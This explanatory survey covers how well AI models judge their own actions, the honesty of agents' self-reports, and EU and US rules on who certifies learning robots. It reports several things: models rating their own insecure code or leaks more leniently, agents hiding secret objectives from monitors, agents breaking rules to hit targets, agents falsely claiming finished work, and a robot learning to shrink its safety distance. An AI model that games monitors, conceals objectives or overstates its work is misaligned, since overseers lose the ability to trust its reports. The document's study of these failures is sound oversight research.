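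The code risk dataset contains only fixes in which the model had followed the planted instructions and written insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix in the self-rating format as in the baseline, where it reviewed the fix in a fresh conversation.

In the office email dataset, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The reverse also happened, but five to ten times less often.

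Telling the model who had written the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues put the same insecure fixes in a fresh conversation and either said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or did not name an author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10. The ratings depended instead on whether the fix appeared where the model's own output would be.

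Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the code risk test and found no consistent effect on the bias. They suggest that where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, the extra text may have made the action look less like the model's own recent work.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tests and did not study long tasks, in which software often condenses the earlier conversation. The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is also very high for a judge that only reads the code. In the comments on the forum version of *Self-Attribution Bias*, the alignment researcher Wu noted that nearly all the models rated GPT-5's fixes lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. He asked whether the bugs were too easy or the models were poor judges of code. In either case, the difference between the formats would remain, but its size on other code would be harder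 to predict.

### Why fixed examples give a false picture

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples produced by other models or people. This makes the test repeatable but hides most of the bias on the coding datasets. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as though it had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-rating formats. Across pairs of models, the bias appeared mainly when the same model had written and rated the code.

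Suppose a team collects 1,000 fixes by other models and inserts each into the monitor's earlier turn. The monitor rates 95 per cent of the faulty ones below 7, so the team lets the agent merge anything it rates at 7 or above. In use, the agent rates its own faulty code two points higher than it would rate another model's. Faulty code that would have received a 5 or 6 is now merged, and the team could not have detected this from its test data, which contained only other models' fixes.

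One commenter on the forum asked how much of the bias came from the action appearing twice in the conversation, and how much from the process that led up to it. In the cross-model comparison, another model's fix presented in the same way produced a weaker bias, so the presentation alone does not fully explain the effect. Models seem to recognise their own output, but Khullar and colleagues did not establish how.

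Fixed examples do not always hide the bias. Ratings still shifted on the computer use dataset, which contained only prepared actions. The evidence conflicts for fixed essays about ethical dilemmas. According to the paper's text, models mostly judged an essay less harmful when it appeared to be their own, but the paper's table of average shifts labels seven of ten models as more self-critical.

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there, but this loses the savings from reusing computation. The reviewer is also less independent than a separate monitor can be, because the same model has the same gaps in knowledge in both conversations. Developers who keep the follow-up question can at least measure how well it works on actions that the agent itself has just produced.

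### Style, labels and self-preference

Researchers had already reported self-preference, in which language models favour their own writing when they choose between two texts. Self-attribution bias is a different effect. A model might prefer its own text because it is better or because its style is familiar. In the tests of self-attribution bias, the action is identical in both conditions, so neither style nor quality can explain the change in rating.

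Much of the measured self-preference may reflect uncertainty, since a judge that cannot solve a question may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and for the other model's 36 per cent of the time, only the four-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured effect. Some self-preference remained, and most of the models were old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

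Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the models then judged the selections. When the judges were not told which model had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

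A bias returned when selections were labelled. Judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, showed this pattern.

This result is closer than it looks to Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters. On the scale from 1 to 7, which covers six points, the label moved the scores by about 5 to 10 per cent of the range, compared with 5 per cent (half a point out of 10) in Khullar and colleagues' study. The remaining gap may come from the task, since a label has more room to influence a judgement of a story's originality than a judgement of insecure code.

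### A self-judge on a panel of four

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) reports a much smaller effect. The benchmark has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with the rules an agent must follow. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or break the rules to hide it. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only gives it an incentive to do so.

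Li, Fung and colleagues tested 12 models. The share of runs with a violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Four of the 12 models also judged the runs, scoring each from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. The median score decided the verdict, and the main results left out each judge's score for its own runs.

When Li, Fung and colleagues removed the self-judge, 6 of 318 verdicts changed, all from safe to misaligned, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

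Including GPT-5.5's own score could change the verdict on one of its runs. It gave itself 0, and the other three judges gave it 0, 3 and 3. The median of all four scores is 1.5, which counts as safe, but without GPT-5.5's own score it is 3, a violation. In all six cases the outside judges were split two to one. If all three had found a violation, the model's own score could not have changed the verdict.

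The panel and the format are two reasons why the effect is much smaller than in Khullar and colleagues' tests. Each self-judge received the full record of the run in a new prompt, with the same scoring guide as the outside judges. This format is close to the baseline condition. The guide also described what counts as a violation, so less depended on the model's own standards. Finally, Khullar and colleagues measured changes in one model's ratings, while the other study measured changes in a panel's verdicts.

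The self-judges' own scores show somewhat more leniency than the panel's verdicts do:

| Model | Violations it found in its own runs | Violations the outside judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 of 78 | 49 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 of 80 | 35 of 80 |

The outside judges found 101 violations in these runs, and the models missed ten of these when judging their own runs. GPT-5.5 missed 3 of its 17 violations, Grok 4.20 missed 3 of 49, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 4 of 35. GPT-5.5 also found a violation in one run that the outside judges considered safe. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were stricter than the other judges when scoring other models' runs, so general leniency is unlikely to explain why they missed violations in their own. A fresh conversation may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it, but the numbers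 are too small to be sure.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Despite these results, asking a model about its own conduct may still be useful, because the model may have information that an outside reviewer lacks, such as a private instruction or a step it skipped. The difficulty is getting the model to report that information.

Ordinary training can discourage a model from reporting its own misconduct. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut and the grader does not notice. If one score covers both the work and the report, an honest report lowers the score by revealing the shortcut, so training rewards the model for leaving it out.

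*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's confessions method, by Joglekar and colleagues, in which a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty, independently of how well the model did the task, so admitting a shortcut does not lower its task score. The trained models missed few cases of misbehaviour. However, the training changes the same network that does the ordinary work, so it could in theory affect performance there. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works.

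Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report error rates for a related method in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reported whether its answer was correct. The training examples involved no secrets or tools.

Li, Phuong and Tan then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book group travel while secretly favouring one airline. The researchers chose objectives that a monitoring model would find hard to spot, and afterwards asked the trained model whether it had a hidden objective.

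| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for admitting a hidden objective | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither. The trained model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1 per cent of cases. This rate and the F1 score together imply that it failed to admit to a real one in roughly 4 per cent of cases.

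The results held in three of the four tasks when the model could also offer an innocent cover story. They were weakest for questions about harm. Some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful, and the researchers suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe". The training made the model's conduct easier to discover afterwards but did not make the model any less likely to complete the hidden objective.

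Confessions use the previous-turn format, in which Khullar and colleagues found models to be lenient. Wu, a co-author of the confessions paper, confirmed this in the forum discussion. After seeing the comparison between models, he accepted that they judge themselves more leniently in this format and said he was "somewhat surprised". Khullar and colleagues had not tested models trained to confess, and such training may counteract the bias. They also note that research on confessions and self-reports tests models on their own actions, so its published error rates should already include any remaining bias.

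### Honest error and concealment

The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, so the model had access to the correct answer. The experiment therefore tests whether training can overcome concealment, and reveals little about violations that a model does not recognise. Rewarding honesty cannot expose those violations, because a model that has unknowingly broken a rule will report without deception that it complied, just as Cruise's car reported a side impact.

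Li, Fung and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of how common such cases are. They gave each model the scoring guide and asked it, in a separate conversation, to judge the runs in which the panel had found a violation. The 11 models failed to recognise 51 of 298 violations (about 17 per cent). The share missed ranged from 4 per cent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview to 39 per cent for the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The panel may have been wrong in some of these cases, since no person checked its verdicts. But if the figures are roughly right, even an honest report would have left out a substantial share of some models' violations.

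The other 83 per cent are harder to interpret. Li, Fung and colleagues use "deliberative misalignment" only to describe cases where a model breaks a rule and later judges the same conduct unethical. The term does not establish that the model had identified the violation when it acted. The later prompt is a direct question about misconduct with a list of what counts, whereas the original task emphasised a target.

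An agent may change a file it was told to leave alone and then report that it followed every instruction. A developer can give the record of its actions to the same model in a new conversation. If the model still finds nothing wrong, it probably does not recognise the violation, and more honesty training would be the wrong remedy. The developer instead needs a clearer rule, or a program that compares the changed files with the list of protected ones.

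If the model does find the violation in the new conversation, ignorance is a poor explanation for the false report. The model may have been concealing the violation, but self-attribution bias would produce the same pattern in a model that wasn't trying to conceal anything. Khullar and colleagues similarly argue that monitors can seem to collude with the agents they check without any hidden plan, so this behaviour is not decisive evidence of one. To show concealment, the developer would need further evidence, such as a secret instruction or recorded reasoning about how to avoid detection.

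Asking a model in advance how it would behave is even less informative than asking it to report on finished work, which can at least be compared with the record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' behaviour with their answers to abstract questions about how they would behave. The correlation was only 0.04 when models were asked directly about themselves, and 0.16 when they were asked about AI assistants in general. The general questions also removed most of the models' tendency to understate harmful behaviour. Models' abstract statements about themselves therefore seem to reflect mostly general knowledge about AI systems.

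### Reports on finished work

Two studies from late 2026 made that comparison. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and report how they had done it. They tested 12 models, including the Claude 5 family and three versions of GPT-5.6. All the files fitted within the models' working memory, so every review was feasible.

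An agent overclaims if it reports work in its final response that its own record shows it did not do, regardless of intent. The test was lenient because an agent got credit for a file if a single line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results.

Even so, agents failed to open every file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

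| Report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The first two groups make up the 80.4 per cent of incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. This share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not finished missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate some of the work to other agents raised the number of complete reviews, but between 83 and 100 per cent of the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading,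 depending on the model.

Earlier honesty training had not solved the problem. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, but 93.6 per cent of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the rest of training may still reward the appearance of success, because a grader who sees only a convincing report cannot tell whether the work was done. They did not test that explanation. They studied only ordinary final reports and did not question the agents afterwards, so they could not tell whether a separate confession would have disclosed the gaps. The study used only five scenarios, all designed to be demanding, so its rates should not be applied to agents' work in general.

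*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. In a random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. Of the false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after a user challenged them, 69 per cent overstated the task's success. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

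Many of these claims could be honest errors. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported, without checking, that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code had skipped every command because each block of commands began with a comment.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that reads a report alongside the record of the work. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 score of 93 per cent, which averages its performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it had the same records but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims. The test did not measure how accurately GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 model, reports its own work. The newest models in Smyth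 and colleagues' results on self-reports are Claude 5 and GPT-5.6, so a developer that adopts a newer model would have to repeat the comparison with its own records.

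## Who may certify under the law

A developer can choose who checks a coding agent's work: the agent itself, another model or a person. A company that sells robots has less choice, because product law determines who must assess them. The main EU law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

The regulation would cover a wheeled inspection robot like the Husky, but drones come mainly under aviation law and cars under vehicle law. The regulation also excludes machinery built specially for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. Its requirements protect people's health and safety and, "where appropriate", property, while mission risk is a matter for the buyer and seller.

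### Self-assessment and its exceptions

For most machines, the manufacturer does the whole assessment in four steps:

1. It assesses the risks over the machine's lifetime, including foreseeable misuse.
2. It designs the machine to meet the regulation's health and safety requirements.
3. It compiles technical documentation and keeps it for at least ten years.
4. It draws up a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine.

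By making the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance. The European Union's reason, given in the regulation's recitals (the numbered explanations before the legal text), is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is "best placed" to assess the product.

Annex I lists the exceptions. Its Part B has 19 categories, including chainsaws, devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions. A manufacturer may assess these products itself only if it follows harmonised standards (officially recognised European technical standards) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

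The six categories in Part A always need a notified body:

- removable mechanical transmission devices, such as the shaft that carries power from a tractor to a baler;
- guards for those devices;
- lifts for servicing vehicles;
- portable cartridge-operated tools, such as nail guns that use an explosive charge;
- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions;
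- machines with built-in systems of that kind.

In the last category, the notified body assesses only the learned system, not the whole machine. A robot maker that buys a learned safety component that already has a certificate does not need another certificate just for building the component into its machine.

### Two robots under the rules

A safety function is one that helps protect people from a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Using machine learning therefore puts a robot in Part A only if the learned software performs a safety function.

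Suppose a robot's learned software only plans inspections, using old corrosion readings to decide which pipes to visit first. A conventional laser scanner and controller stop the robot when someone comes near. If the planner fails, the robot may visit the wrong pipe or waste its battery, but the scanner still protects people. The maker can do its own assessment of this robot. That would change if the planner were also the only thing keeping the robot out of rooms where people work, because a bad plan could then injure someone.

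Another robot has learned software that decides from camera images when to stop near a person. This is clearly a safety function. Who may certify it depends on whether the software is "self-evolving" and whether its maker sells it as a separate product:

| Stopping software | Sold separately | Built into the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Trained and then fixed, if "self-evolving" covers any trained model | Notified body | Notified body |
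| Trained and then fixed, if "self-evolving" covers only learning in use | Manufacturer, if standards cover every requirement | Manufacturer |

The bottom right cell is an inference from the definitions. The regulation defines a safety component as something sold independently, so the Part B entry for person detectors does not seem to apply to software sold only as part of the robot. On that reading, a neural network could control when the robot stops for a person even if no one outside the company had assessed it.

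Both robots must also follow the rules for autonomous mobile machinery. They must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it. Where a human supervisor is needed, the robot must not operate while the remote supervision function is inactive. Under this rule, a robot that lost its radio connection probably could not keep driving. The substation trial did not cover this case.

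### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or any trained model, including one that no longer learns after it is sold.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, whenever the learning took place. It also notes that the vast majority of deployed models are fixed, so this reading would bring certifiers much more work.

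The recitals can support either reading, though their wording fits the narrow one better and the stated purpose fits the broad one. They exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The narrow reading is supported by the fact that a fixed neural network can no longer learn and, since engineers trained it and then froze it, has not evolved by itself in any ordinary sense. However, nobody programmed its behaviour directly, which supports the broad reading. The European Union also gives data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and at least the first two apply just as much to fixed models.

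According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four manufacturers' associations considered the meaning unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay because it found Annex I clear, and pointed out that notified bodies can gain accreditation for AI without harmonised standards, partly by demonstrating their procedures on test models. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

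Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by November 2026 the Commission's expert group had endorsed four chapters of an official guide, but the official guide's editors had not agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions. The official guide will not be binding, so a court may have to decide.

Until then, the maker of a fixed person detector would be wise to use a notified body. This may waste time and money, but if the certificate is required, the robot cannot legally be sold without it. For detectors sold separately, both readings may require a notified body. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly, and a manufacturer that cannot rely on complete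 standards needs a notified body even under Part B.

### When behaviour changes after sale

The regulation allows a machine to learn but restricts what it may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must not alter its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. If its behaviour is self-evolving, its control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

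Suppose the risk assessment requires the camera-guided robot to stop at least two metres from a person. After many false alarms near one doorway, the robot learns to stop at 1.5 metres instead. The regulation forbids this change, whatever the justification. These limits resemble Fisher and colleagues' certified bounds, but the manufacturer has to prevent the robot from crossing them, and reporting a crossing is not enough.

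Software updates from the manufacturer come under different rules. The original risk assessment must cover any updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A later change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

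Anyone who makes such a change, other than a consumer modifying their own machine, takes on the manufacturer's duties and must arrange a new assessment. The third condition makes the definition quite narrow. For example, an unplanned update might make the robot worse at recognising crouching people. If restoring the old software fixes the problem, no new guard is needed, so the update might not count as such a change. The manufacturer would still have to correct a robot that no longer met the safety requirements.

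The rule is also written for modifications carried out by a "natural or legal person", and a robot that learns dangerous behaviour on its own is neither. The manufacturer would probably still be responsible, because it designed a control system that could make a forbidden change.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, finds that robot-safety standards provide no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes, and that there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. Changes outside the model's weights, for example in a separate add-on or a piece of code, are easier to audit because engineers can compare the old and new versions directly.

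An audit also needs records, and the regulation requires two kinds:

| Record | How long it must be kept |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving machines | One year after collection |

The records are only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. If an injured technician brings a claim after 18 months, the software version will still be on record, but the data showing why the robot failed to stop may be gone. On the narrow reading of the disputed term "self-evolving", a robot with a fixed model may not have to keep the decision data at all.

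### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied alongside the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of a robot with learned safety software would have had to satisfy both. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to such robots. The Machinery Regulation's start date and its six categories stayed the same.

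The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The new text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to add them to that regulation with effect by 2 August 2028. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on how the Commission words them.

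This could leave robots subject to the Machinery Regulation without the detailed AI requirements for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, where they exist.

The AI Act's own assessment rules still apply to AI in some other products and to listed uses such as recruitment. Depending on the system, the provider either assesses it internally or uses a notified body. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not by itself require third-party assessment if the law on that product allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards.

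*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that both routes assume someone can assess the system at one point in time. That works poorly for a system that keeps learning. The Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined and documented them in advance. For instance, an engineer could plan for a detector's threshold to move between two values. It is less clear whether a provider has "foreseen" a change if it knows the limits of a system's drift but cannot predict its direction. The Commission had not addressed this when the paper appeared in April 2026.

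### Cars in the United States

American vehicle law relies even more on self-declaration. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, does not approve the vehicle before sale. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it.

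The federal standards developed around equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, in cars with human drivers. A manufacturer's declaration that a car meets them is therefore little evidence of how well its software drives. A driverless car could meet the standards and still start moving with a pedestrian underneath it.

State permits give regulators some control before an accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend its permits for driverless cars, as it did with Waymo in November 2026, but the Cruise case showed how much this control depends on companies' own reports.

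### Monitoring machines in service

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of machines already on the market when the risks make this appropriate, but not to monitor every machine continuously. If they have reason to believe that a machine does not comply, they must correct, withdraw or recall it, and if it is dangerous they must also inform the authorities immediately.

This gives a robot's self-assessment some legal weight. If a robot reports to its manufacturer that its camera now misses people at three metres, the manufacturer could hardly claim later that it had no reason to suspect a problem, even though the report is not a formal finding. A manufacturer that collects such reports therefore needs someone to read them.

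Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic inspections were not designed for automated driving. CERTAIN, an EU-funded project, is developing a system to assess cars throughout their lives using data collected on the road.

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint from August, proposes a component for robots that it calls an Independent Conformance Monitor. It would record evidence of how the robot behaved, in case a regulator or court needs it. The preprint sets out eleven requirements for the monitor, each with a test that a third party can carry out. It also derives three constraints:

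- **Response time** keeps the monitor out of any loop that has to react to danger. Unlike the monitor in a Simplex design, it records what happened and leaves the stopping to other components.
- **Calibration** limits the smallest deviation it can detect. If a distance sensor always reads five centimetres too far, averaging a thousand readings removes most of the random noise but leaves the five-centimetre error.
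- **The reference value** must not come from the start-up period. A motor might draw 20 amps for a moment when it starts and 5 amps afterwards. A monitor that learned 20 amps as normal would miss a fault that raised the current to 12, and the record would look perfect.

The last of these is the most worrying, because the record would then support a false claim of compliance. The preprint reports no trial of the monitor. An independent component would not by itself make the assessment independent in the ISO/IEC sense. If the robot's maker supplies the monitor, sets its limits and holds the data, the assessment is still first-party.

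### The case for each kind of assessor

Self-declaration is quicker and uses what the manufacturer knows. It is also cheaper, which matters in an industry where the European Union estimates that about 98 per cent of companies are small or medium-sized. But a manufacturer that is about to miss a launch date has a reason to interpret a doubtful test result in its own favour.

A notified body has a smaller conflict of interest than the manufacturer because it has no product to launch, but the manufacturer still pays its fees. Delay is a more serious drawback for software. If the manufacturer releases an update every month and each review takes two months, robots will always be running software that is at least two months old, which could be dangerous if the update fixes a fault in the person detector.

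The rules on foreseen changes suggest a compromise in which a notified body could approve the limits, the planned kinds of update and the tests that each update must pass. The manufacturer could release updates within those limits, but any update outside them would go back to the notified body. This is close to dynamic certification, and it would suit the robot that stops for people better than a full review of every version. The notified body would still need to repeat some of the tests, because the scheme would depend on the manufacturer running them honestly.

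Outside checks are also spreading to AI developers, though so far by voluntary agreement rather than law. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### Who is liable for a wrong verdict

A machine's own assessment does not count as a certificate under any of these laws. The manufacturer makes the declaration, a notified body issues the EU certificate if one is required, and a public authority grants the permit. A machine may choose between options that people have approved in advance, as the tractor and the baler do, and its findings may be used as evidence.

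If the camera-guided robot wrongly finds that it is within its limits, drives on and injures a technician, it cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The technician would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, so a missing record can count against the manufacturer. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from updates or learning under its control.

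A notified body's certificate does not remove the manufacturer's responsibility. Similarly, under American law, compliance with federal vehicle standards does not exempt a carmaker from ordinary claims for damages.

The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. If the robot hits a transformer on the substation platform, the wind farm's owner has to rely on its contract, its insurance or national law.

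*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes it as unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or the "evolution mechanism" should answer for physical harm from behaviour that a robot developed by itself. The mechanism cannot pay damages, so in practice the dispute would be between the manufacturer and the operator. Suppose a robot learned to ignore people in orange overalls because the operator kept overriding its stops near them. The manufacturer could blame the operator for the overrides, and the operator could reply that the robot should never have been able to learn this behaviour.
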